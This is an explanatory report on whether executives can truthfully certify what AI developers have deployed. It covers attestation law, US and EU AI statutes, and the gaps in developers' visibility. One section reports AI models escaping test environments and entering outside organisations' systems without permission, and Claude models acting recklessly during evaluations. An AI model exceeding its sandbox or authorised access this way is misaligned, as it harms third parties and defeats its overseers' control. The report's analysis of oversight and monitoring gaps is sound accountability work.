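# How reliable are executive attestations about what AI developers have deployed?

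## What is an executive attestation, and why does ignorance matter?

An executive attestation is a formal statement by a company's leader, or by the company through its leader, that certain facts are true. Executives make these statements so that other people can rely on them. For example, a chief executive certifies the accounts to investors, and a supplier certifies to a government buyer that its product contains no banned component. Some recent statutes require the largest AI developers to state publicly how they handle severe risks. Outsiders often want to know which models an AI company has deployed, where, and for whom. Almost no one outside the company can see this directly, so outsiders depend on the person who signs the attestation.

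Like outsiders, the executive who signs an attestation may be unable to see what the company has deployed. If the statement is false, the executive may be lying or may not know, and outsiders can't tell which from the signature.

Standards bodies use the word "attestation" a little more narrowly. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary page from a European data-infrastructure association, reproduces the International Organization for Standardization's current definition, in which somebody issues a statement that a product or company has demonstrably fulfilled "specified requirements". Electropedia's *attestation* (2013), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, specifies that the decision to issue the statement comes "following review". Both entries note that the assurance is not, by itself, a legal guarantee. Standards writers call the statement a declaration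 when a supplier vouches for its own product, as in NIST's *Suppliers Declaration*, and keep "certification" for outside bodies. American lawyers and officials also use "certifies" for an executive who signs for her own company, and they mean the same thing by it as "attests".

The standards definition takes it for granted that somebody demonstrated something before anybody signed. With executives, that is the part in doubt.

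### A certificate about Claude

In 2026 American defence contractors began to receive demands for a simple deployment certificate stating whether they used Claude. The US Department of War (the Pentagon) had asked Anthropic, which makes Claude, to relax contract terms against using it for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. Anthropic refused, and in March the department designated it a "supply-chain risk". According to AFP's *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic as supply-chain risk* (2026), no US company had received that label before, and it would oblige contractors to certify that they do not use Claude in their Pentagon work.

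The designation rested on two statutes, and the courts have split over them. Burke Kappler, a technology trade association lawyer who is critical of the outcome, recounts both rulings in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). On 27 August, a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the exclusion of Claude under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). So the certificates still have a legal basis.

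The people signing these attestations are customers of an AI developer, but they have to vouch for where a particular model is running inside a large organisation, just as a developer's executives do when they describe their own deployments.

### Four things a signer can certify

Contractors received different kinds of requests. *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes forms with a single tick-box, long questionnaires about subcontractors and future plans, and certificates that prime contractors (the companies that deal directly with the government) drafted for their own suppliers. One tick-box was so badly worded that a contractor could arguably have ticked either answer. Across these requests, a signer might be vouching for any of four different things.

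The simplest attestation states a fact, such as "model X is not in use at customer Y". Such a statement is true or false whatever the signer thinks. The US Supreme Court explained this in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), a case about what a pharmacy company had told investors. If a chief executive announces that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market, but a competitor brought out a sharper one last month, her statement is false even if she hasn't heard about the new television.

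Now suppose she puts "I believe" in front. The sentence then reports her belief, so it is false only if she doesn't believe it or if it also includes a false fact (such as "because we use a patented technology"). If she is sincere but wrong out of ignorance, the reader bears the risk instead of the company. Omnicare had written that it believed its contracts complied with the law, and the investors who sued did not dispute that it was sincere, so the Court held that the sentences were not untrue statements of fact.

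Under the Court's ruling, a sincere opinion can still mislead, because a formal opinion may imply something about the work behind it. If a company writes "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having asked a lawyer, or against its lawyers' advice, the sentence can mislead by what it omits. Leaving out one junior lawyer's doubt would not be enough if six senior colleagues had overruled it. The Court also observed that precision implies effort. An executive who believes there are 1.3 million televisions in the warehouse has presumably had someone count them, while one who believes there is "enough supply" may not have. The ruling concerned securities filings, but the justices drew on the general law of misrepresentation, so their reasoning probably applies to other kinds of statements too.

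A signer can also certify compliance with a rule, which looks like a statement of fact but includes a legal judgement. In March 2026 Anthropic argued that the first of the two designations applied only to customers who used Claude "as a direct part of" Department of War contracts. On that reading, a contractor whose marketing staff write copy with Claude complies but could not truthfully sign "we do not use Claude". Mayer Brown warned that some of the requests were arguably broader than the contract clauses behind them, and advised contractors to specify which contracts and uses an answer covers.

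Finally, an attestation can describe a process, such as "we searched these records in this way". The standard wording for federal bids combines a process with a fact. It appears in *Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act Orders* (2023), from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's purchasing rulebook. By submitting an offer, the bidder represents that it "has conducted a reasonable inquiry" and that it "does not propose to provide or use" a banned product. Even the factual half leaves some room for argument, since it is unclear whether a bidder "proposes" to use a component it has never heard of.

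The process half sounds stronger than it is. A companion clause, FAR's *Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act Orders—Prohibition* (2023), defines a reasonable inquiry as one designed to uncover information already "in the entity's possession", and it need not include an internal or third-party audit. If a subcontractor runs Claude and has told nobody, the bidder can make that inquiry honestly and find nothing. By contrast, in one of the certificates that prime contractors wrote for themselves, the subcontractor certifies a "verified absence" of Anthropic products after a comprehensive audit of its systems and its own vendors. Both documents would go into the file as proof that Claude is not there, but only the second requires a search beyond what the company already has on record.

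### The ladder of mental states

Whether an ignorant signer is liable depends on the content of the certificate and on what the law requires her to have known. Lawyers call the required mental state scienter. In *Borden v. United States*, a case about violent felonies, a plurality of the U.S. Supreme Court listed four mental states from most to least blameworthy: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The ALI Adviser's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code* gives the definitions Justice Elena Kagan took from the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes. A person acts knowingly when she is aware that a result is "practically certain", and recklessly when she "consciously disregards" a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

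For false statements, purpose matters less and two other levels matter more. One is willful blindness, which ranks just below knowledge and which many laws treat as knowledge. The other is liability regardless of fault, which ranks below negligence and requires only that the statement be false.

Suppose a contractor's chief executive ticks "does not use" on the tick-box certificate, but one of her software teams working on the covered contract has a coding tool that runs on Claude. Here are five versions of this executive.

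| Mental state | What it means | The chief executive who ticked the box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual knowledge | She is aware that the statement is false | She has read a software inventory that lists the tool |
| Willful blindness | She believes it is probably false and deliberately avoids confirmation | A manager says Claude is probably in the coding tools; she tells him not to send the list |
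| Recklessness | She consciously disregards a substantial risk that it is false | She knows that teams pick their own tools and that nobody has checked, and signs anyway |
| Negligence | She misses a risk that a reasonable person in her job would have noticed | It never occurs to her that a coding tool might run on Claude |
| No fault | She took reasonable care and was wrong | She orders a proper search, and it misses the tool |

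A law that sets its minimum at one of these rows holds liable the signers in that row and every row above it. If the minimum is actual knowledge, four of the five executives are not liable, including the one who told her manager to keep the list to himself. The False Claims Act, under which the government recovers money it paid out on false claims, sets the minimum at recklessness by defining "knowingly" to include actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. That standard covers the first three executives but not the two who were merely careless or unlucky. The securities provision in *Omnicare* is stricter still and makes a company liable to its investors even for innocent misstatements. A similar rule for the tick-box would cover all five executives.

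Mayer Brown reported that many of the longer questionnaires end with a certification of accuracy that cites the False Statements Act, a criminal statute. An executive who does not know the facts should care more about what mental state triggers the penalty than about how severe it is.

The wording of an attestation also affects how much the executive's mental state matters. If the tick-box sentence began with "I believe", even a rule with no fault requirement would have trouble with the fourth and fifth executives, because each of them did believe it. The only argument left would be that the statement was misleading by omission, since a reader would have expected some inquiry and there was none. A process certificate has the opposite effect, because an executive knows whether she ordered a search even if she has no idea whether Claude is in the coding tools.

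### How far a signature should move a reader

Liability determines who pays once an attestation has turned out to be false. Before then, a regulator or anyone else who receives one has to decide how much to believe it.

Scholars of evidence have long treated this as a two-stage problem. *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* traces the idea to the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore. The fact-finder has to assess a witness's credibility before using her testimony as evidence that the event happened. The evidence scholar David Schum later divided credibility into three attributes, which a 2016 blog post, Secular Frontier's *How to Think about Historical Evidence about Anything, Part 1*, lists as veracity, objectivity and observational sensitivity. Veracity is whether the witness believes what she testified. The other two concern how she came to believe it. Objectivity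 is roughly whether she followed the evidence rather than her hopes, and observational sensitivity is roughly whether she was well placed to observe.

*Can a Bayes’ Net approach capture intuitive use of sequential testimonies* (Madsen, Connor Desai and colleagues) presents a probability model that similarly treats a witness's trustworthiness and her access to accurate information as independent. In two studies, the model fit well with how likely people thought a defendant was to be guilty after hearing testimony. People therefore seem to make allowance for a witness who was badly placed to know, at least in a courtroom setting. It is less certain that they do so when a chief executive signs an attestation.

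An executive who signs a false attestation either does not know it is false or is lying.

P(signs | statement false) = P(unaware) + P(aware) × P(lies when aware)

The vertical bar means "given that", and all terms on the right also refer to cases where the statement is false. The formula assumes that a signer who doesn't know about the problem will sign.

In a purely illustrative example, one executive at each of 1,000 companies is asked to certify that the company has no undisclosed deployments. Of these companies, 20%, or 200, do have one. In 60% of those 200, the executive is unaware of it, so 120 executives sign a false statement without knowing. The other 80 know. One in ten of them lies, so 8 sign and 72 refuse. At the remaining 800 companies, the statement is true and every executive signs.

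That makes 928 signed attestations, of which 128, or 13.8%, are false. A signature therefore lowers the reader's estimate of the chance of an undisclosed deployment from 20% to about 14%, which is a small reduction for a formal certificate. Of the 128 false attestations, 120 came from executives who did not know about the deployment and 8 from executives who lied.

| Illustrative case | Unaware | Lies when aware | Signs although false | Chance of an undisclosed deployment after the signature |
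| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 60% | 10% | 64% | 13.8% |
| Nobody lies | 60% | 0% | 60% | 13.0% |
| Signers better informed | 10% | 10% | 19% | 4.5% |
| Few unaware, many lie | 10% | 60% | 64% | 13.8% |

In this example, ignorance undermines the certificate far more than lying does. Eliminating lying would lower the chance that the certificate is wrong by less than one percentage point. Cutting unawareness from 60% to 10%, with the lying rate unchanged, would lower that chance to about 4.5%.

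Ignorance is not always the main problem. The last row swaps the two rates, and the signature is exactly as uninformative as before, this time because of lying. Awareness and honesty count equally in the formula. A signature is informative to the extent that a signer with something to disclose would refuse to sign, which requires her to be both aware and honest. At the starting point, only 36% of such signers are both (40% × 90%). The lower of the two rates is the one to improve.

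The 60% is the share of executives who are unaware at companies with an undisclosed deployment, not at all companies. It could be that high because something at those companies may already have kept the news from reaching executives. However, careful executives do not sign whatever they are handed. Mayer Brown told contractors to avoid "certifying more than the company has actually verified". If executives took that advice, many of the unaware ones would qualify their answers or decline to sign, and an unqualified signature would be more reliable.

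A change in one rate can also change the other. Under a law that punishes only actual knowledge, an executive who fears the penalty can avoid it either by telling the truth or by staying ignorant. If such a law ended lying altogether but raised unawareness from 60% to 64%, the increase would cancel the whole benefit. If unawareness rose to 70%, the reader would be worse off than before the law, with a chance of about 15% instead of 14%.

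The federal purchasing rules create a mild version of this incentive. A contractor must report a banned product within three business days of identifying it or hearing about it from a subcontractor, so a company that never learns of one has nothing to report. The FAR clause seems intended to limit this problem, since it also requires contractors to check the government's list of exclusion orders at least every three months and to make an inquiry whenever a new order could affect their supply chain. But this is the same reasonable inquiry as before, which does not require an audit.

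## What must AI developers certify today, and who signs?

Executives at AI developers have less to sign than the contractors who use the developers' models. In 2024, California nearly required a senior executive at each of the largest developers to sign an annual safety certificate. The laws that California and New York later passed forbid developers from making false statements about severe risks, but neither specifies an executive who must sign.

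### The certificate California almost required

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the version of 8 April 2024, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer that concluded before training that it could "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, had to certify the basis for that conclusion under penalty of perjury. A developer that couldn't rule this out had to certify each year that it was following the bill's safety rules, and its chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign. A later draft from the California Legislature extended the penalty of perjury to the annual certificate, so for part of 2024 the bill would have exposed a named executive to prosecution for signing a false certificate.

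An executive who signed without knowing the facts would have risked perjury. Perjury has to be wilful, but section 125 of California's Penal Code treats an unqualified statement that a person does not know to be true as equivalent to one she knows to be false. The safest course would have been to find out the facts or qualify her statement.

Wiener dropped the perjury clause in August 2024, after objections from industry and others. According to Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, "certifications" became "statements" that developers would send to the state's Attorney General, and the bill no longer created any new criminal liability. Existing law on filing false documents with a public agency would still have applied. TechRepublic reported in *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with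 Amendments from Anthropic* that the version that passed included some changes Anthropic had suggested.

Even after these amendments, the text that the California Legislature passed at the end of August required the chief technology officer or a more senior officer to sign the statement every year, and also within 30 days of a model's first commercial or public use. The statement also had to describe "the process used by the signing officer to verify compliance", including the materials she had reviewed, the testing behind the statement and how to contact any outsiders she had relied on. The April version had no similar requirement. An executive who had reviewed nothing would have had to admit it in writing or lie about what she had done, and she couldn't have blamed that lie on ignorance.

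Other clauses would have given the signing officer information whether or not she sought it. From 2026, an outside auditor would have examined the developer's compliance every year and signed the results. Employees could have reported violations anonymously, and the company would have had to share those reports at least quarterly with its officers and directors, except anyone a report implicated.

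The penalties were less suited to punishing false statements. The Attorney General could have sought a civil penalty only if a violation caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety, so a false statement that caused neither would have brought no fine, though a court could still have issued an injunction. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. The bill covered a newly trained model only if that computing power cost more than $100 million, so the maximums would have started at about $10 million and $30 million.

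Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024.

### SB 53: a ban on false statements, with no signer

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, again with a threshold of 10^26 operations, and places most of its duties on "large" ones, which have annual revenue above $500 million. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and must publish a transparency report with every new frontier model.

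The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* bars frontier developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, or about how they manage that risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Large developers also may not make false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The ban isn't limited to documents the law requires, so it seems to cover blog posts and interviews too.

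SB 53 does not require any named executive to sign these documents. The framework must describe the company's "internal governance practices", but the developer decides who is responsible for what, and all the statements are made in the company's name.

The ban itself requires no particular mental state, but the good-faith exception makes mental state relevant. It exempts a statement only if it both "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Suppose a developer announces that all its models went through the tests in its framework, but one team skipped them. If the executive responsible for the announcement checked properly and received a wrong answer, the exception protects the company. If it never occurred to her to check, she was sincere but probably not reasonable. On this reading, a violation of SB 53 requires at least roughly negligence, and of the five executives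 who ticked the box in the Claude example, only the one who ordered a proper search would be protected.

A court could read the statute more generously. If the developer had no system for telling executives about skipped tests, its lawyers could argue that, in the circumstances, the executives had no reason for doubt. The Attorney General would presumably answer that it was unreasonable to make the announcement without such a system. The statute doesn't settle that dispute, or whose good faith counts when the speaker is a company. The engineers who skipped the tests knew the announcement was false, but the person who wrote it did not.

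The California Legislature's *California § 22757.15* (2025) allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue. The fines apply only to large frontier developers, so smaller ones must still obey the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk but don't face this penalty. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

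The bill was tougher until shortly before it passed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, listed the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. Legislators added the good-faith exception, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and moved risk assessments of models that developers use internally out of public view. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Those audits would have been the law's main way of discovering that a sincere statement was wrong.

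Ignorance doesn't fully protect the company, because the penalty clause also covers a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and the good-faith exception doesn't extend to that. In the example of the skipped tests, a developer that had checked properly would avoid a penalty for the announcement but could still be penalized for skipping the tests, if the Attorney General found out.

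SB 53 mostly requires developers to describe their models and risk assessments, rather than say where the models are running. The transparency report gives a model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions. Large developers add summaries of their risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators were involved. They do not have to identify customers. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which excludes internal deployment. Large developers cover internal use in a confidential summary of "any assessment" of the catastrophic risk it poses, which they send to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Because the summary covers assessments, a model that nobody has assessed could be missing from it.

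### New York drops "knowingly"

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. In its summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the amendments as aligning the act with California's.

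The alignment made the law on false statements stricter in one way. A National Law Review summary of the earlier text reports that developers could not "knowingly" make false or materially misleading statements in documents produced under the act. A signer who did not know a document was wrong would not have broken this rule, however little she had done to check. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, removed "knowingly" and adopted California's ban and good-faith exception almost verbatim. To qualify for the exception, a developer must have been reasonable as well as sincere. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

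New York also makes large developers register. The disclosure statement lists the company's names, offices and main owners, along with three people who can answer official inquiries. The act doesn't make these contacts vouch for anything. If the statement contains false information, the state can charge the company $1,000 for each day it fails to correct it, and this clause has no good-faith exception.

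The state's Department of Financial Services seems to have enough authority to add a signature requirement. The office within the department that runs the scheme can prescribe the form of the disclosure statement, decide what information goes in it and consider further reporting requirements. The department already makes the banks and insurers it supervises certify each year whether they comply with its cybersecurity rules.

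New York's new AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September, as Spangler reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). It has since opened registration, and on 17 November the Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

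Both states also require developers to report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that causes injury. California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York allows 72 hours after the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Under New York's rule, a developer therefore can't delay a report by refusing to conclude that an incident occurred, but the 72 hours don't begin until someone at the developer knows the facts.

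Illinois will follow with its own law, SB 315, which starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

### Negligence in the European Union

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one way to do this. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined. A company that signs commits to a safety framework and to giving the European Commission's AI Office a report on each such model. The commitments belong to the company, not an individual executive.

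The fines come from the act, so they also apply to companies that did not sign the Code. The Commission can fine a developer that "intentionally or negligently" breaks the rules for general-purpose models, or that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The required mental state is close to the one in SB 53, but a developer with $10 billion in turnover could face a fine of $300 million, 300 times California's maximum for a single violation.

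### The FRONTIER Act would have outsiders sign

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would set national rules. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsors the bill, whose text dates from July. It lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

The bill would bring back signatures, but from people outside the company. A large frontier developer would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it had followed its safety framework, and the lead auditor would sign a certification of the results. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed verification organisation to assess their safety measures at least every six months. The partner in charge would certify that the report "is accurate and does not omit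 any material information", and that the organisation was qualified and free of conflicts of interest. No executive of the developer would have to certify anything comparable, though the developer's own staff have the information.

The bill would hold the developer's own public statements to a weaker test than California's SB 53 does. In its transparency reports, a developer could not "knowingly make an inaccurate statement" or knowingly convey a false impression. The bill has the same good-faith exception as SB 53, but it would almost never apply, since it is hard to say something in good faith while knowing that it is inaccurate. The ban also covers only those reports, while SB 53 covers any statement about catastrophic risk.

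The bill would punish a developer for false statements it publishes about a new model only if it knew they were false, but would punish even honest mistakes in what it tells the government. A very large developer would have to report to an Under Secretary of Commerce after each outside assessment, and could be punished for a material misrepresentation or omission in that report whatever it knew. The outside verifier would have seven days to alert the Under Secretary after concluding that something in the report was no longer accurate. Submitting false information in a registration would carry a penalty of $10,000 a day, even if the developer didn't know it was false.

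The table shows how these clauses apply to the five executives from the Claude example, assuming that each executive's state of mind counts as the company's.

| Rule | Mental state in the text | Whose false statement is punishable | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | None, but exempts statements that are sincere and reasonable | All except the executive who searched properly | $1 million per violation |
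| Amended RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Intentional or negligent | All except the executive who searched properly | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act, transparency reports | "Knowingly" | The executive who knew, and perhaps the one who told her manager not to send the list | $1 million per violation per day |
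| FRONTIER Act, reports after an assessment | None | Possibly all five | $1 million per violation per day |

The federal bill's daily penalties could cost a developer that gets caught more than SB 53's penalties would. If a court decided that a false report is a continuing violation for as long as it stays online, leaving one up for a month would cost up to $30 million.

Under the bill, the public would learn little more about deployment than it does under SB 53. A developer could delay publishing a transparency report if it had deployed the model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, as long as it gave the report to the Under Secretary. But the verifiers would have to cover catastrophic risks from internal use.

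The only criminal penalty is in the later sections. The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and anyone who wilfully violated the order, or directed others to, could go to prison for up to ten years. That clause would not make it a crime for an executive to sign a false statement.

The bill's final section would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that place "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about transparency, audits or incident reports in this area. That would probably displace the false-statement bans in California and New York, although developers and states could argue over whether "new" covers existing laws. General laws against fraud would survive. If the bill passed as written, a developer that was careless about the truth in a transparency report might face less legal risk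 than it does now.

### What chief executives sign for investors

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the chief executive and finance chief of a company that has sold shares to the public must certify each periodic report it files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Among other things, they certify that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material untruth. This duty applies at Alphabet (which owns Google), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which have filed such reports for years, and at Anthropic, which listed in November 2026. A developer whose securities are all privately held generally has no such duty.

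When a company goes public, its top executives and most of its directors sign the registration statement, which describes the business to the first public investors. *Omnicare* concerned this kind of document. The company is liable for misstatements in it, even innocent ones, but an individual who signed can defend herself by showing that she made a reasonable investigation and had reasonable grounds to believe what it stated. SB 53 places no comparable burden on any individual. Anthropic's leaders therefore had a stronger personal reason to look into the facts when they sold shares than when they publish a report on a new model's risks.

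These filings were designed for investors, and the SEC's rules require companies to describe their business, finances, legal disputes and material risks. The rules don't require a company to list the models it has deployed or describe what it runs internally. Under accounting rules, a company must disclose that a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, but it doesn't have to name the customer.

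If a company describes its models or safety testing in a periodic report, the chief executive's certificate covers that description. How useful this is depends on whether an error would be material, meaning that it would matter to investors. A false sentence about one model is more likely to be material at Anthropic, where models are the whole business, than at Alphabet, which earns most of its revenue from advertising. An internal deployment that brought in no revenue and had caused no trouble would probably not need to appear in either company's report.

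## What can executives not know about their own deployments?

Between January and July 2026, Claude models broke into the computers of several outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic didn't find out until it went looking, and its first search missed one of the cases.

### Four incidents and two imaginary certificates

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin checking two days later whether Claude had done anything similar, and within another day it had found three incidents.

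The tests ran in environments built by Irregular, an outside evaluation firm. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither company knew about the misconfiguration. The review covered 141,006 test runs, and the earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations before it published its findings on 30 July, and neither organisation had noticed anything.

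Anthropic found the fourth incident in August. It had done the July search in a hurry and relied on AI agents, and the search missed a set of transcripts (logs of what a model wrote and did) from other runs with internet access. Staff found these transcripts while assembling material for METR, an evaluation organisation that was preparing an outside investigation. The transcripts included an incident from January involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

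Anthropic said on 9 September that it had then searched much more widely. It scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses. About 2% of them, or 9.2 million, went on to a review by Claude. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

On Anthropic's account of who knew what, one of its executives could have sincerely signed two false certificates that summer. The first, dated 1 June, would have stated that no Claude model had entered an outside organisation's systems without permission during the company's tests, although the January incident and at least one other had already happened. The second, dated 1 August, would have stated that there had been only three such incidents, which left out the January one.

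The second certificate would have taken far more work, and most readers would have trusted it more. But the July search went wrong in selecting which transcripts to read, so reading the selected ones more carefully would not have helped. Anthropic's actual statement in July, that it had reviewed 141,006 runs and identified three incidents, was closer to a process certificate. That statement was still true in September, but its implication that the reviewed runs were all the runs in which Claude could have reached the internet turned out to be wrong.

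It's debatable how much blame the June signer would deserve. Anthropic listed several precautions that could have exposed the problem sooner, including checking the internet connections before each test and reading the transcripts more thoroughly. Anthropic added in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its monitoring had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all", and that it had generally reviewed only a sample of their transcripts afterwards. So Anthropic had the evidence, but nobody had read the right part of it. The signer is either the careless executive or the unlucky one in the Claude tick-box example, depending on how much reading one thinks was reasonable before July.

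A certificate of "only four" would be better founded, though the wide search is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Finding the four known incidents again tests the search, but four is a small sample. A search that catches only three quarters of such incidents would still find all four about 32% of the time (0.75⁴), and one that catches half would do so about 6% of the time. These figures assume that any unknown incidents are as easy to spot as the known ones, which may be optimistic.

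The number of incidents a certificate must cover also depends on its wording. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own testing. That incident isn't one of the four. A certificate would have to include it if the wording covered "Claude", but not if it covered "our evaluations". A certificate about "deployed" models might leave out all five incidents, since the models were being tested.

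Anthropic also changed its mind about why the incidents happened. In July it thought they were closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models, because the models had believed their targets were part of the exercise. It inferred this belief from the models' written reasoning. By September, after further experiments, Anthropic had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way, and that its own claims about their beliefs had been too strong. An executive who certified the cause in July would have been relying on the models' own account.

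### Six places where the developer can't see, or hasn't looked

Anthropic could get the transcripts of the test incidents once it decided to, but it can't get transcripts for much of what its models do. The main gaps differ in who has the record and why the developer can't get it.

| Where the model is used | Who holds the record | What keeps it from the developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Through a cloud company | The cloud company or its customer | Contract |
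| By customers with data-retention limits | The customer, or nobody | Contract terms that the developer chose to offer |
| On classified networks | The government and its contractors | Technical separation and secrecy |
| On downloaded copies | Whoever runs the copy, if they keep logs | Technical, after a choice to release the model |
| Inside the developer | The developer | Choices about what to monitor |
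| Behind subsidiaries and other intermediaries | The intermediary | Contract, and sometimes concealment |

### Cloud companies

Many businesses buy Claude through a cloud company instead of from Anthropic. On Amazon's Bedrock service, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, processes customers' data and does not share it with Anthropic. On another AWS product, Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic processes the data itself and can see the traffic. Anthropic's inability to see Bedrock traffic is therefore a result of contractual arrangements.

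A developer with a strong enough model can renegotiate such a contract. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, AWS required Bedrock customers who wanted to use them to switch on a setting that let AWS retain their data and share it with the model's provider. The first arrangement lasted three days. On 12 June, according to InfoQ (2026), AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to withdraw both models from all users, citing a US export-control directive. Fable 5 later returned to Bedrock. Customers must still switch on retention by default, but Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* now specifies that the retained data stays with AWS. The same applies to Google's cloud customers.

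Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers more use than the company can see. It binds people who use Claude through cloud providers and resellers, as well as the end users of products built on Claude. An executive could truthfully certify that the policy applies to all of these people without knowing whether any of them follow it. Partners can also depart from their agreements with the developer, as Microsoft did when it tested GPT-4 in India without approval.

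### Customers whose data the developer agrees not to keep

Under "zero data retention", the developer does not store a customer's prompts or the model's answers. Anthropic withdrew this option for its strongest models in June and began requiring 30 days of retention. It explained that some misuse is visible only across many requests, for example when an attacker keeps rewording a forbidden request until one version gets through.

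Large companies objected to the data retention requirement, and by September Anthropic was backing away from it, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). In August, OpenAI had announced its own system for monitoring without retaining prompts.

*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the replacement, which Anthropic designed with more than 100 customers, including some of the largest US banks. The customer can store the data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of that data for serious misuse and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. No Anthropic employee has to look, so a bank's compliance officer could learn that somebody had tried to build a cyberweapon with Claude while Anthropic's executives heard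 nothing about it.

The customers have good reasons for wanting this, since some handle privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports that outsiders may not be allowed to read. But Anthropic had already explained why it needed stored data to detect some attacks, so it knew it was giving up some ability to detect them. It is giving up more during the changeover, because it is offering eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for a limited time, according to *Covered Models*, its list of the models under these rules. Anthropic's real-time filters still run on that traffic, but if a new kind of misuse is discovered later, Anthropic will have no stored prompts to search for it.

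Even the 30-day rule would be little help to an executive who has to certify what happened over the past year. Anthropic found the January test incident in August. If that had been a customer's session under that rule, the record would have been deleted by March, unless somebody had flagged it or the law required Anthropic to keep it.

### Military use of Claude

In January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. The following month, two unnamed sources said the military had used Claude during the operation, according to Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026).

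Accounts conflict on what Anthropic knew about the reported use of Claude in the US raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. A senior official told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether its software was used in the raid. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Department of War, or with partners beyond routine technical matters. SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* recounts that, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources, an Anthropic employee had asked a counterpart at Palantir, the software company through which the military used Claude. *AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro in US military raid* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that another unnamed source told Fox News that Anthropic "has visibility into classified and unclassified usage" and was confident that all of that usage complied with company policy.

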